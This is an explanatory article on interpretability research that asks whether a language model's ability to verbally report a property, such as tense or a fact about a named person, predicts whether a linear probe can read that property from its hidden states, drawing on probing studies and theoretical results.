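# Does verbal reportability of a property predict its linear decodability inside a language model?

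## What do reportable and linearly decodable mean, and how is each measured?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. With enough training, it can also answer questions about what it has read. Given the sentence "Yesterday, we watched a movie" and a question about its tense, a capable model replies "past". Researchers can also find the tense without asking the model. They record the numbers the network computes while it processes sentences like this one, and train a small classifier to classify the tense as past, present or future from those numbers alone.

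A property here is a feature of an input sentence, such as its tense, language, or truth. It is reportable if the model states it correctly when asked. It is linearly decodable if a linear probe, a very simple classifier, can recover it from the numbers the model computes internally, on inputs not used to train the probe. By these definitions, a property could be one without being the other. Whether the two occur together matters in practice because interpretability research, which studies what a model computes internally, relies heavily on linear tools, and some researchers hope these tools will find information missing from the model's answers.

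### Hidden states and the residual stream

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) describes how a language model processes text. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which changes the vector at every token position, partly by bringing in information from other positions. A last matrix turns the final vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the model picks one as the next token.

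A hidden state is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) uses the movie sentence as an example and works with Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. If the tokenizer splits the sentence into six tokens (five words and a comma), the model computes 192 hidden states, or nearly 800,000 numbers. The model's representation of the tense could be in any of these hidden states, so a claim about decodability has to name a layer and a position.

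The running vector at a given position is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper on Anthropic's Claude models, describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer it holds little beyond the identity of the current token, so the vector at "movie" can carry the sentence's tense only after later layers have added information from "Yesterday" and "watched". Models of this kind process text from left to right, so the vector at "Yesterday" never reflects "watched". Researchers therefore usually read a sentence's properties at its end. The probes in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) recovered a sentence's subject, verb and object from the vector at its full stop.

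### The linear probe

For a yes-or-no property such as "this sentence is in the past tense", a linear probe computes

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b)

Here the h's are the coordinates of the hidden state, the w's are weights, b is a constant called the bias, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. p is the probe's probability for "yes". The weights define a direction, and the probe classifies hidden states by how far they lie along it. With three tenses, the probe has one set of weights and one bias per tense, and a softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities that sum to one.

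Training changes only the probe's weights and biases, while the language model stays frozen, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) describes. Training lowers the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). Valer and colleagues trained on 80% of 10,000 English sentences labeled for tense and tested on the remaining 20%. A probe with 4,096 weights can fit a good deal of noise in 8,000 sentences, so only its performance on the 2,000 unseen sentences shows whether it has found tense. A researcher who tries every layer and keeps the best also needs to make that choice using data separate from the final test.

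A probe can be trained on the model's own answers instead of the true labels. Valer and colleagues fitted their main probe this way, then also scored it against the truth. When the model makes systematic errors, such a probe can predict the model's answers but fail to predict the truth.

A high probe score also means little without a simpler method's score for comparison. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), linear probes for the capabilities that an input requires reached 92.5% to 94.8% accuracy across four models. Classifiers that saw only the text reached 83% to 86%, so using the hidden states added about nine points. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), a rule based on length alone beat both probes in all 20 runs of a pooled evaluation.

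Whether a property appears linearly decodable can depend on how it is defined. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached 62% to 75% accuracy. When the experimenters relabelled the same pieces as "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99%. With only the first labelling, they would have concluded that the network does not store the board linearly.

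### Reportability

Anthropic's plain-language summary of the Claude work describes reportability as what a model could talk about if asked, whether or not it is talking about it now. Measuring this requires asking the model, and the result depends on the model, prompt, scoring rule and pass mark used.

Valer and colleagues asked two models about several properties and scored the answers with F1, a measure between 0 and 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. When asked to identify the language of a sentence, Llama-3.1 scored 0.97 and Gemma-2, a smaller model from Google, scored 0.59. If a property counts as reportable at a score of 0.8 or higher, language is reportable in Llama-3.1 but not in Gemma-2. Both models did worse when asked whether a sentence expressed an opinion or a fact than if they had always given the more common label, which would have scored 0.64.

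A model's answers also depend on how the prompt is worded. One of the methods that Valer and colleagues compared needs a different prompt template, and with that template Gemma-2's answers about language leaned heavily towards "Arabic" and "Swahili". They suggest the template as the likely cause. Few-shot prompts, which show the model some solved examples first, reduce such failures by making the permitted labels and format clear, but they do not eliminate them. In *Structured but Silent*, with four solved examples in the prompt, the four models named the required capabilities correctly 54% to 69% of the time. Whether that counts as reportable depends on the accuracy threshold chosen.

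The scoring rule can also change the result. Suppose that after the question about the movie sentence, a model gives probability 0.6 to the token "The", 0.2 to "past", 0.1 to "present" and 0.05 to "future". Greedy scoring takes the most likely token, "The", and records a miss, although the model might have gone on to write "The sentence is in the past tense". Valer and colleagues compare only the permitted answers and rescale their probabilities to sum to one, so "past" wins with 0.57. This second rule is more lenient and usually closer to what we want to know, but it can credit a model with an answer that no user would ever see.

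### The claim in two halves

The idea that reportability predicts linear decodability means both that reportable properties are linearly decodable and that unreportable ones often are not.

Both bear on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of hidden states. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses have such directions, from a strong version, in which all or nearly all do. Smith considers the weak version well supported and the strong one speculative, while Braun calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for language models of the current type. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. They also object that the weak version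 is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a feature that fails the test was not one of the "some". They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time, with an error tolerance fixed in advance.

A property can be linearly decodable even if its values don't lie along one direction. For example, if the days of the week form seven tight clusters on a circle, a straight line can separate any one cluster from the other six, so a linear probe can still tell Tuesday from the rest. A network could also build its hidden states linearly and still have features that a linear probe can't recover. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the network adds up one vector per feature, from linear accessibility, where a linear readout recovers the feature.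 If only k of m features are active at a time, a vector with on the order of k·log(m/k) coordinates is enough when the decoder may be nonlinear, but requiring a linear decoder changes the number of coordinates needed.

Smith comes closest to stating the first half, but reports it as other people's reasoning. Models can recall facts for which nobody has yet found a feature, and researchers infer that many features remain to be found. Smith replies that this follows only if the strong hypothesis is true. Citing the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith points out that a system can have knowledge tacitly. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, with no part of it representing the rule. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) prove a conditional version in *All or None*. If one affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant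 vector) takes the hidden state before a question to the state after it, at least in the directions that separate the candidate answers, then a linear probe can recover the model's answer probabilities from the earlier state. The theorem does not establish how often real questions meet this condition.

No named researcher seems to advocate the second half, that what a model cannot report is nonlinear. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closest. It gives evidence that a model can report a small set of representations but not a much larger volume of other processing, though it does not describe that other processing as nonlinear.

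### Comparing two rates

"Predicts" is a statistical word, and it calls for two rates. One is the share of reportable properties that are linearly decodable. The other is the same share among unreportable properties. Take an invented survey of 100 properties:

| | Linearly decodable | Not linearly decodable | Share decodable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable (60) | 48 | 12 | 80% |
| Unreportable (40) | 30 | 10 | 75% |

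In this table, reportability is a weak guide to decodability, because 80% of the reportable properties are decodable and so are 75% of the others. Of all 100 properties, 78 are decodable, so learning that a property is reportable raises the estimated chance that it is decodable only from 78% to 80%. The five-point difference between the rows is also smaller than its standard error, which is about nine points at these sample sizes. If only 10 of the 40 properties in the bottom row were decodable, the rate there would be 25%, and reportability would be a useful guide.

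The top left cell holds properties like tense, which the model reports well and a probe decodes. The top right holds properties that the model reports correctly but linear methods fail to recover from the same states. Lee and colleagues cite the relation between a company and its chief executive as an example. The bottom left holds properties that a probe decodes well but the model reports badly. Probe scores can mislead here, because some can be reproduced from static word vectors without any language model. The bottom right is the hardest cell to interpret, because a property that neither method recovers may be stored nonlinearly or may be absent.

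The choice of properties affects everything in the table. Researchers can only probe for properties they have thought of and labelled, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) observes that nobody can presume to know in advance which properties a model represents. A model trained on human text can probably name the same properties that people can name and label. If so, the bottom row has too few of the strange properties that would best test the second half.

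### Before or after the question

Suppose the prompt is "Yesterday, we watched a movie. What is the tense of the previous sentence?" A probe at the final question mark reads the hidden state from which the model is about to produce "past". At the last layer, the model itself turns that state into an answer by a fixed linear map, so a linear probe there should almost always succeed when the model does. Success is much more informative at the end of the first sentence, where the probe reads the context-only state, the hidden state before any question. If a linear probe finds the tense there, the model has computed it in the ordinary course of processing the sentence and left it in an accessible form.

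The order of the prompt matters for the same reason. If the question comes before the sentence, every hidden state in the sentence can reflect the question. Valer and colleagues put their instruction before the sentence when they collect the model's answers, but they take the context-only states from a separate run on the sentence alone.

### Standard safeguards

The oldest worry about probes is that the probe learns the task by itself and the hidden states merely identify the input. To test for this with a control task, the experimenter gives each word a fixed, arbitrary label and trains an identical probe on these labels. The model cannot have represented an arbitrary labelling, so the probe's score on the control task measures its capacity to memorise, and only the gap between the real score and the control score counts as evidence about the hidden states. Valer and colleagues use a related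 check in which they shuffle the hidden states among the sentences and retrain the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaces the trained classifier with a prompt to the model, which leaves the probe much less room to learn the task itself. The drawback for the present question is that this makes the measure of decoding resemble the measure of reporting.

Nonlinear probes serve as a comparison. According to the forum post *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability*, success with a linear probe suggests that the concept is already available to a simple readout, while success with a nonlinear probe shows only that some combination of the available features yields it. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present but not in a linearly decodable form. If both fail, the information may be missing, though a better probe could still find it.

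Neither check shows that the model uses what the probe finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation, which probes can establish, and using it, which requires an intervention to establish. In the intervention, the experimenter changes the hidden state along the probe's direction and looks for the corresponding change in the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, connect the two in a formal account of concept directions, but the connection can fail in practice. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction for manipulating them.

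*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies most of these safeguards to one small property, whether an English word begins with a vowel sound and so takes "an". Kim and Lee trained a linear probe on the vectors of words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university", where a probe that had learned only spelling would fail. It classified 41 of 41 exceptions correctly in one model, 39 of 41 in a second and 49 of 50 in a third. After they removed the probe's direction from the vectors, a new linear probe did no better than chance in cross-validation, and a nonlinear one stayed near chance. They also built 500 artificial words, varied each only along that direction, and had the models translate Chinese sentences containing them. The models' preference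 moved from "a" to "an" as the direction predicted. However, they report a dissociation between the models' ability to choose the right article and their answers to explicit questions about sound. An intervention can therefore show that a model uses a direction for the output being tested, here the choice of article, but the model's answers about the same property can still depend on something else.

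## Why might a question the model can answer have a linearly stored answer?

Once a model has read both a text and a question, its answer is linear in its hidden state for a trivial reason. The last step of the network is a softmax over dot products. Write x for everything the model has read, f(x) for the final-layer hidden state at the last token, and g(y) for the unembedding vector of token y, which is that token's row in the output matrix. In the notation of Marconato and colleagues, the probability that y comes next is

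p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the same exponential over the whole vocabulary. Dividing the probability of "yes" by that of "no" cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm leaves

log [p(yes | x) / p(no | x)] = f(x)·(g(yes) − g(no))

This is a linear probe with weights g(yes) − g(no) and no bias, and it needs no training. If the model gives "past" a probability of 0.2 and "present" 0.1 after the question about the movie sentence, then f(x) has a dot product of ln 2, about 0.69, with g(past) − g(present). The identity also holds for wrong answers and for pairs of meaningless tokens. A probe at this position can only confirm what the output already showed. The open question is whether the answer is also linear in f(s), the state after the text s without the question.

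### Relational linearity

Relational linearity is the property that would carry the linear structure back to the earlier state. Write s+q for the text followed by question q. Marconato and colleagues say that a model represents q linearly if one matrix A and one vector b satisfy

f(s+q) = A f(s) + b

for every text s. A and b may depend on the question but not on the text. The equation also only has to hold within a chosen subspace. The natural choice is the one spanned by the differences between the candidate answers' unembedding vectors, because no other direction affects which candidate wins. The idea goes back to work by Paccanaro and Hinton in 2001, in which entities are vectors and relations are matrices. The matrix for "is the capital of" would take the vector for "Rome" to the vector for "Italy".

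The probe follows in one line. The logit of y, the score that the softmax turns into a probability, is

f(s+q)·g(y) = (A f(s) + b)·g(y) = (Aᵀg(y))·f(s) + g(y)·b

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A. A linear probe on the context-only state with weights Aᵀg(y) and bias g(y)·b therefore reproduces the model's later answer probabilities among the candidates.

A toy case with two coordinates shows what the matrix does. Let g(past) = (1, 0) and g(present) = (−1, 0). Suppose the question replaces the first coordinate with 1.5 times the second, minus 1, and sets the second to zero. A context-only state of (1, 2) then becomes (2, 0), and the log-odds of "past" over "present" are (2, 0)·(2, 0) = 4. The probe built from A and b has weights (0, 3) and bias −2, so it gives the same value on the earlier state, 3 × 2 − 2 = 4. This probe uses only the second coordinate, while the answer tokens differ only in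 the first, so the direction that stores tense before the question need not resemble the one that separates the answer tokens.

Marconato and colleagues prove that if the difference between two tokens' unembedding vectors is one of the directions the question reads from, then the log-odds between those tokens before the question are a linear function of the model's state after the question. In their example, how strongly the model favours "English" over another language right after a text matches how strongly it favours "yes" when then asked whether the text is in English.

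The converse also holds. If a linear probe on f(s) reproduces the model's answer probabilities exactly, then the log-odds between any two candidates are affine in f(s). Those log-odds determine the part of f(s+q) that lies in the candidates' subspace, so a suitable A and b must exist. For a single question, relational linearity in that subspace and an exact linear probe are therefore the same condition, and neither explains the other. Explaining either requires a reason why a trained network would meet that condition.

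A model that gives the same answer whatever the text also meets this condition trivially, because A can be set to zero. Valer and colleagues screen for such models with a score that is 1 when the answer probabilities never vary and 0 when the answers are confident and evenly spread over the candidates.

### All or none

Two networks can assign identical probabilities to every continuation of every text and still differ internally. For example, multiplying every hidden state by an invertible matrix M and every unembedding vector by the inverse transpose of M leaves their dot products unchanged. A property may therefore be linear in one network only because of the internal coordinates that network happens to use.

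In this simple case the property survives, with MAM⁻¹ in place of A and Mb in place of b. Other changes can break it. If part of the hidden state is orthogonal to every difference between unembedding vectors, a network could transform that part in any way, even nonlinearly, without changing any output. A linear relation that relied on that part could then hold in one network and fail in another with the same outputs. The "all or none" theorem therefore requires that both the directions that separate the answers and the directions of f(s) that the question reads from lie in the part of the space that affects next-token probabilities. Under this condition, relational linearity for a question holds either in all models with the same next-token distribution or in none of them.

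The condition holds automatically when the hidden states and the differences between unembedding vectors each span the whole space. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider the spanning requirement easy to meet in a model like GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer hidden-state coordinates.

Under these conditions, the model's behaviour determines whether a question has a linear answer in the final layer's context-only state, so rewiring the network without changing its behaviour cannot change this. The theorem relies on the softmax, which acts only on the final layer, so it does not constrain the middle layers in the same way. A network could arrange the same information differently there.

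The theorem also does not settle whether "all" or "none" is true. Marconato and colleagues leave to future work "why and how linear properties emerge, if they do at all". They note that studies of language models keep finding parallel vectors where the theorem does not guarantee them, so something else, perhaps the architecture or the training algorithm, must be limiting which models training produces.

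Nielsen and colleagues prove that nearly identical output distributions are not enough either. They construct two models whose hidden states are not linear transformations of each other, then lengthen the unembedding vectors without changing the hidden states. Both models give higher probability to the same answers, and the gap between their output distributions shrinks towards zero, but the mismatch between their hidden states remains. They also found similar mismatches between image classifiers that performed about equally well. A property stored linearly in one company's model therefore need not be stored linearly in another company's model, even if the two make almost the same predictions.

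### Linear structure in the outputs

If linearity is a fact about behaviour, researchers can look for it in a model's outputs without examining its internals. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built tables with a row for each opening text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the log-probability of that token after the opening and the continuation, up to a centring constant. Questions are one kind of continuation, so a row includes the model's answers to many questions about one text.

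If such a table has rank d, then d numbers summarise each opening text, and every entry in its row is a linear function of them. Golowich and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a simple model that keeps a d-dimensional state and multiplies it by a matrix for each token it reads. A ten-token question then multiplies the state by ten matrices, so relational linearity holds for every question.

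Real models fit this picture approximately. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-7b, the table's singular values, which measure how much each extra dimension contributes, fell off as a power law with exponent 0.536. A fixed rank is enough for a given relative error, however large the table grows, when the exponent is above 0.5, but the rank has to grow in proportion to the table when it is below 0.5. A smaller OLMo model had an exponent of 0.374 before training, so models seem to learn this structure.

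The approximation improves slowly as the rank increases, though. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) found that the average error in another small OLMo model fell roughly as the rank to the power −0.1. At that rate, halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. Low rank also makes a linear summary of the text possible without establishing that the network holds one. The d-dimensional state is a mathematical construction, and the proof doesn't show that it is the vector a transformer computes at the end of the text.

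### Why store an answer before anyone asks?

Next-token training does not obviously reward a network for computing a property that only a later question will need. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for why a network might compute it anyway. In "pre-caching", training rewards the network for computing features at one position that only later positions use. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help predict the next token also happen to be useful later.

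Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of random numbers and showed that pre-caching can happen, meaning that a model computes something at one position because it will be useful at a later one. The right output at each position was usually the current number, x, but occasionally it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The trained model computed sin(10x) at every position, although this didn't help with the current output, and linear probes could read it. The researchers then blocked the part of the training signal that runs from later errors back to earlier positions. When the sum was required 10% of the time, this raised the normalised error from 0.016 to 0.97, not far below the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero. In GPT-2-sized language models, they found little pre-caching and favoured the breadcrumbs explanation, in which the features that help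 with the current token also happen to help with later ones. Pre-caching became more important with scale, and was no longer negligible in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) describe another way a model can come to store a feature in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position also appears at others where it has no immediate use. They traced the training signal behind the board representation of a network that predicts legal Othello moves. The network still learned to represent squares that did not affect the next legal move, but the training signal for those squares was weaker. Its total influence, on their measure, had a 95% interval of 4.4 to 10.1, compared with 12.1 to 19.1 for squares that did affect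 the next legal move.

This gives some reason to expect early storage of properties that often help predict ordinary text, such as tense, which affects the form of the next verb. Whether the third word of a sentence has an even number of letters almost never matters to what follows, so training gives a model little reason to compute it in advance. The model could still answer if asked, because a transformer's attention can retrieve information from earlier words. That ability weakens the case for relational linearity in general, because the answer can draw on every position in the text, while f(s) is the vector at only one of them.

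### One direction for many circuits

An answer that the model stores early could still be in a nonlinear form. The usual argument for a linear form is that it helps circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular computations, work together. Many circuits may write the same concept, and many may read it. For example, the name of any basketball player should activate the concept of basketball, which the network can use to answer a question about the player's sport or to predict a mention of an arena later in a news story. If each writing circuit used its own code, every reading circuit would have to handle all of them. Using one consistent direction in each layer avoids this. The argument doesn't apply to a concept that only one circuit writes and only one circuit reads, because those two circuits can use any format that works between them.

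The argument applies to concepts that many parts of the model use, and reportability is only weak evidence that a concept is used this way. A model that answers a question under many phrasings may be reading a shared direction each time, or it may be working out the answer again from the words.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly, in which consistent use does produce a consistent direction. They train a small linear network on items with two binary concepts, shape and colour. They then compare the vector from circle to square among red items with the same vector among blue items. If the cosine between the two is 1, the network has a single direction for shape. After long training, the cosine approaches

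(1 − √(νₓν_y)) / (1 + √(νₓν_y))

where νₓ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the effect of shape alone, and ν_y is the same ratio for the training targets. If both ratios are 0.25, the cosine settles at 0.6. If the targets depend on shape in the same way for both colours, ν_y is zero and the cosine reaches 1, however entangled shape and colour are in the inputs.

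Real networks fall short of this ideal. In a deep image network, the cosine levelled off well below 1. This matters for probes that have to work on new kinds of text. Under Yang and colleagues' approximation, a shape probe trained on red items that misclassifies 2% of blue items at a cosine of 1 would misclassify about 15% at a cosine of 0.5 and 50% at zero. A probe trained on both colours might still do well, because some direction can separate squares from circles even when the two vectors differ.

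### Is there room?

Linear storage also takes more space. When at most k of m features are active at a time, a nonlinear decoder needs about k·log(m/k) coordinates. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) coordinates, and that on the order of k²·log m are enough. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the number of coordinates needed for nonlinear decoding and nearly quadruples the number needed for linear decoding.

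The extra coordinates are needed to limit interference, because a linear probe for one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If the total error has to stay below ε, each of the k active features can contribute only about ε/k, and keeping interference that low among so many features takes many coordinates. Each feature's probe must be orthogonal, or nearly so, to the other features' vectors, but the feature vectors need not be orthogonal to each other. For example, if "cat" adds (1, 0) to the state and "happy" adds (1, 1), the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" alone and the probe (0, 1) reads "happy" alone. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound also applies to yes-or-no features, and that adding a bias and a monotonic activation function to the probe does not avoid it.

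The result is mostly encouraging for the idea that reportable properties are linear. The width a layer needs depends on the total number of features only through its logarithm, so the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its width. Limited width is therefore a poor reason to doubt that a model linearly stores the ordinary concepts people ask about. But the calculation assumes that few features are active at a time. This assumption fits "mentions a cat" better than it fits the full set of questions someone might ask about a text, most of which have a definite answer for every sentence.

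### Exclusive-or

A model can perfectly answer a question about a combination of properties even when the answer is not linearly decodable from the context-only state. For example, suppose that state consists of only two coordinates (a, b), where a is 1 if a sentence is in the past tense and 0 otherwise, and b is 1 if it is in English and 0 otherwise. Each property is linearly decodable, but whether exactly one of them is true (their exclusive-or) is not.

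No line separates the "yes" cases, (1, 0) and (0, 1), from the "no" cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose a probe w₁a + w₂b + c were positive for both "yes" cases and zero or negative for both "no" cases. Its scores would then add up to a positive number over the "yes" cases and to zero or less over the "no" cases, but both sums equal w₁ + w₂ + 2c, so no such probe exists. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four cases correctly, for instance with the rule "yes" if a + b is above 0.5.

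A later layer can compute the answer with two ordinary units. The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and relu(a+b) − 2relu(a+b−1) gives the right value in all four cases:

| a | b | relu(a+b) | relu(a+b−1) | relu(a+b) − 2relu(a+b−1) | Exactly one true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | No |

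The network can delay this computation until it reads the question. Let t be 0 before the model has read the question and 1 afterward. Subtracting 2(1 − t) inside each relu keeps both units at zero until t becomes 1. Setting the log-odds of "yes" over "no" to 6 times the result minus 3 then gives the correct answer a probability of 95% in every case. The property is fully reportable, and it is linearly decodable at the answer position, as every answer is. Before the question, however, no linear probe classifies all four cases correctly.

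If the four cases were equally common, a probe trained in the usual way would do even worse than three out of four, because the weights that minimise cross-entropy are all zero and the probe gives every sentence a probability of 0.5. With uneven data, the failure can be hard to notice. For example, if only 2% of the sentences were both English and in the past tense, the line at 0.5 would classify 98% of them correctly.

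The network could make exclusive-or linear by storing the product ab as a third coordinate, since a + b − 2ab is the answer. But Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests that this would make the directions for the individual concepts less consistent. With shape and colour coded as +1 and −1, they split any function of the two into a constant, a shape part, a colour part and a part that depends on their product. Only the product part can separate the exclusive-or cases, and in their setting it also makes the shape direction differ between colours. A network with perfectly consistent directions for two concepts therefore has no linear answer to their exclusive-or, so the coordination argument for storing simple concepts linearly is an argument against storing their combinations that way. Researchers dispute how far trained models store such combinations anyway.

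No network can linearly store the answer to every possible question. A linear classifier on d coordinates can split at most d + 1 points in every possible way. A hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so the limit is 4,097 points, but thirteen independent yes-or-no facts about a text have 8,192 combinations. Some yes-or-no question about those facts therefore has no perfect linear probe, however training arranges the hidden states.

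### The premise the inference needs

A property can be reportable without being linearly decodable before the question is asked. The inference from reportability to linear decodability holds if the question only selects an answer that the model has already stored. By the end of the text, the model must have computed the property and stored it at the position the probe reads, in a form that an affine map can carry to the answer tokens. If the question instead triggers further nonlinear computation, or makes the model retrieve information from earlier words, the inference fails even when every answer is correct. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the hidden states, because the answers can be the same in both. Storage before the question is plausible for the tense of a sentence, which later words depend on whether or not anyone asks about it, but much less plausible for a combination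 of conditions that a user makes up in the prompt.

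## When a model knows the answer, how often can a linear map read it before the question?

For a fact about a named thing, the context-only state is the state just after the name. A model that completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" may already encode the instrument at the token "Davis". Here, Miles Davis is the subject, "plays the instrument" is the relation, and "trumpet" is the object. If relational linearity holds for this relation, one affine map takes the state at "Davis" to "trumpet" and the state at the end of "Cat Stevens" to "guitar". *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) looked for such maps in 47 relations, and most later work starts from its method.

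### Estimating the map from slopes

Let s be the subject's hidden state at a middle layer, and F(s) the final-layer state from which the model predicts the object. Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, but a smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance. The Jacobian J of F at a point s₀ is the matrix of its slopes there: the entry in row i and column j gives how fast output coordinate i changes with input coordinate j. Close to s₀,

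F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

This holds for any smooth function, so it is evidence of linear storage only if slopes measured at a few subjects also give the right answers for others.

Hernandez and colleagues took eight subjects per relation. For each one, they gave the model a prompt containing the other seven with their objects, followed by the subject itself, and computed the Jacobian Jᵢ and the offset F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ. The average Jacobian W and the average offset b define the linear relational embedding, or LRE:

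LRE(s) = βWs + b

The factor β corrects slopes that are too shallow. For example, if F(s) = tanh(s), an S-shaped curve, and two subjects are at −1.5 and 1.5, the slope at each is 0.18, but the line joining them has a slope of 0.60, more than three times as steep. In four relations, Hernandez and colleagues found that the averaged Jacobian underestimated the real change by factors of 2.5 to 4.3. They chose β = 2.25 for their main model, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

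They then applied the LRE to new subjects, used the model's output matrix to turn each result into a token, and compared that token with the model's top token for the full prompt. The share of matches is the LRE's faithfulness. In GPT-J, mean faithfulness across relations rose from 0.43 at β = 1 to 0.59 at β = 2.25. At β = 0, when the map gives every subject the same answer, mean faithfulness was still 0.17.

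### Forty-seven relations

Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the model completed correctly, so everything they tested was reportable. Their results estimate what share of reportable relations are linearly decodable, but not what share of unreportable ones are. In 48% of the relations, the linear map (LRE) matched the model's answer for more than 60% of subjects. The match rate was 98% for comparative adjectives, 95% for past-tense verbs and 88% for capital cities.

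The LRE failed almost completely on some relations that GPT-J could answer. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but neither the LRE nor any other linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% faithfulness on that relation. The LRE reached 7% for a person's father and 14% for a person's mother. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the model decodes these facts nonlinearly, perhaps because the range of possible names is too large to encode linearly in one layer. Garg and colleagues' capacity bound makes a simple lack of room less likely, since the required width grows only logarithmically with the number of names. The LRE may also have failed because eight examples are too few to estimate a map onto 968 different fathers.

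In "The capital of France is", the relation and the solved examples come before the subject, so the state at "France" can depend on the question. To check whether this mattered, Hernandez and colleagues applied the fitted maps to states from prompts containing only the subject's name, and faithfulness was similar. This is good evidence that the model's states contained the answers even when the prompt didn't ask for them.

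Whether a linear map can read the answer also depends on the layer. For the sport an athlete plays, the LRE worked from layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then failed abruptly. When the experimenters removed the words of the relation, so that the sport came directly after the name, faithfulness kept improving in later layers. Late layers apparently replace facts about the subject with information for predicting the next word, so a linear map fitted there can miss a fact that an earlier layer stores linearly.

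Hernandez and colleagues also used the inverse of W to calculate how to change the state at "Miles Davis" so that the model would answer "guitar". They measured how often such edits worked, a rate they call causality. It was higher than faithfulness for almost all relations, and reached 31% for chief executives. An LRE with low faithfulness can therefore still capture directions that the model uses.

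### How often the fact appears in training

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the variation between relations to the training data. They counted how often each subject and its object appeared in the same training sequence, in the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo models, and compared the counts with the causality of LREs for 24 factual relations. They preferred causality to faithfulness because an LRE can easily match a model that keeps repeating one token.

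Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the logarithm of the subject-object co-occurrence count, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. Average causality passed 0.9 once subjects and objects had co-occurred about 1,100 to 2,000 times in the two larger models, and about 4,400 times in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo. The stage of training made little difference. Relations with frequent enough pairs already had good LREs after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of training.

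Merullo and colleagues also compared linearity with accuracy, which comes close to testing whether reportability predicts linear decodability. Across relations in OLMo-7B, causality (how often edits through the LRE worked) correlated at 0.74 with the model's accuracy when the prompt contained five solved examples, so accuracy accounts for about 55% of the variance in causality. Some of this correlation probably comes from frequency, because frequent facts are both easier to recall and more linear. For example, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time for this relation, in which a star and its constellation co-occurred only about 21 times on average.

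### Salience

In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026), Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues trace the variation to how the model represents the subject. They found the same spread in the newer OLMo-3-7B as in GPT-J, with an LRE matching the model 87.5% of the time for capital cities and 7.5% for a person's father. They then tried to predict these scores without using any information about the relation.

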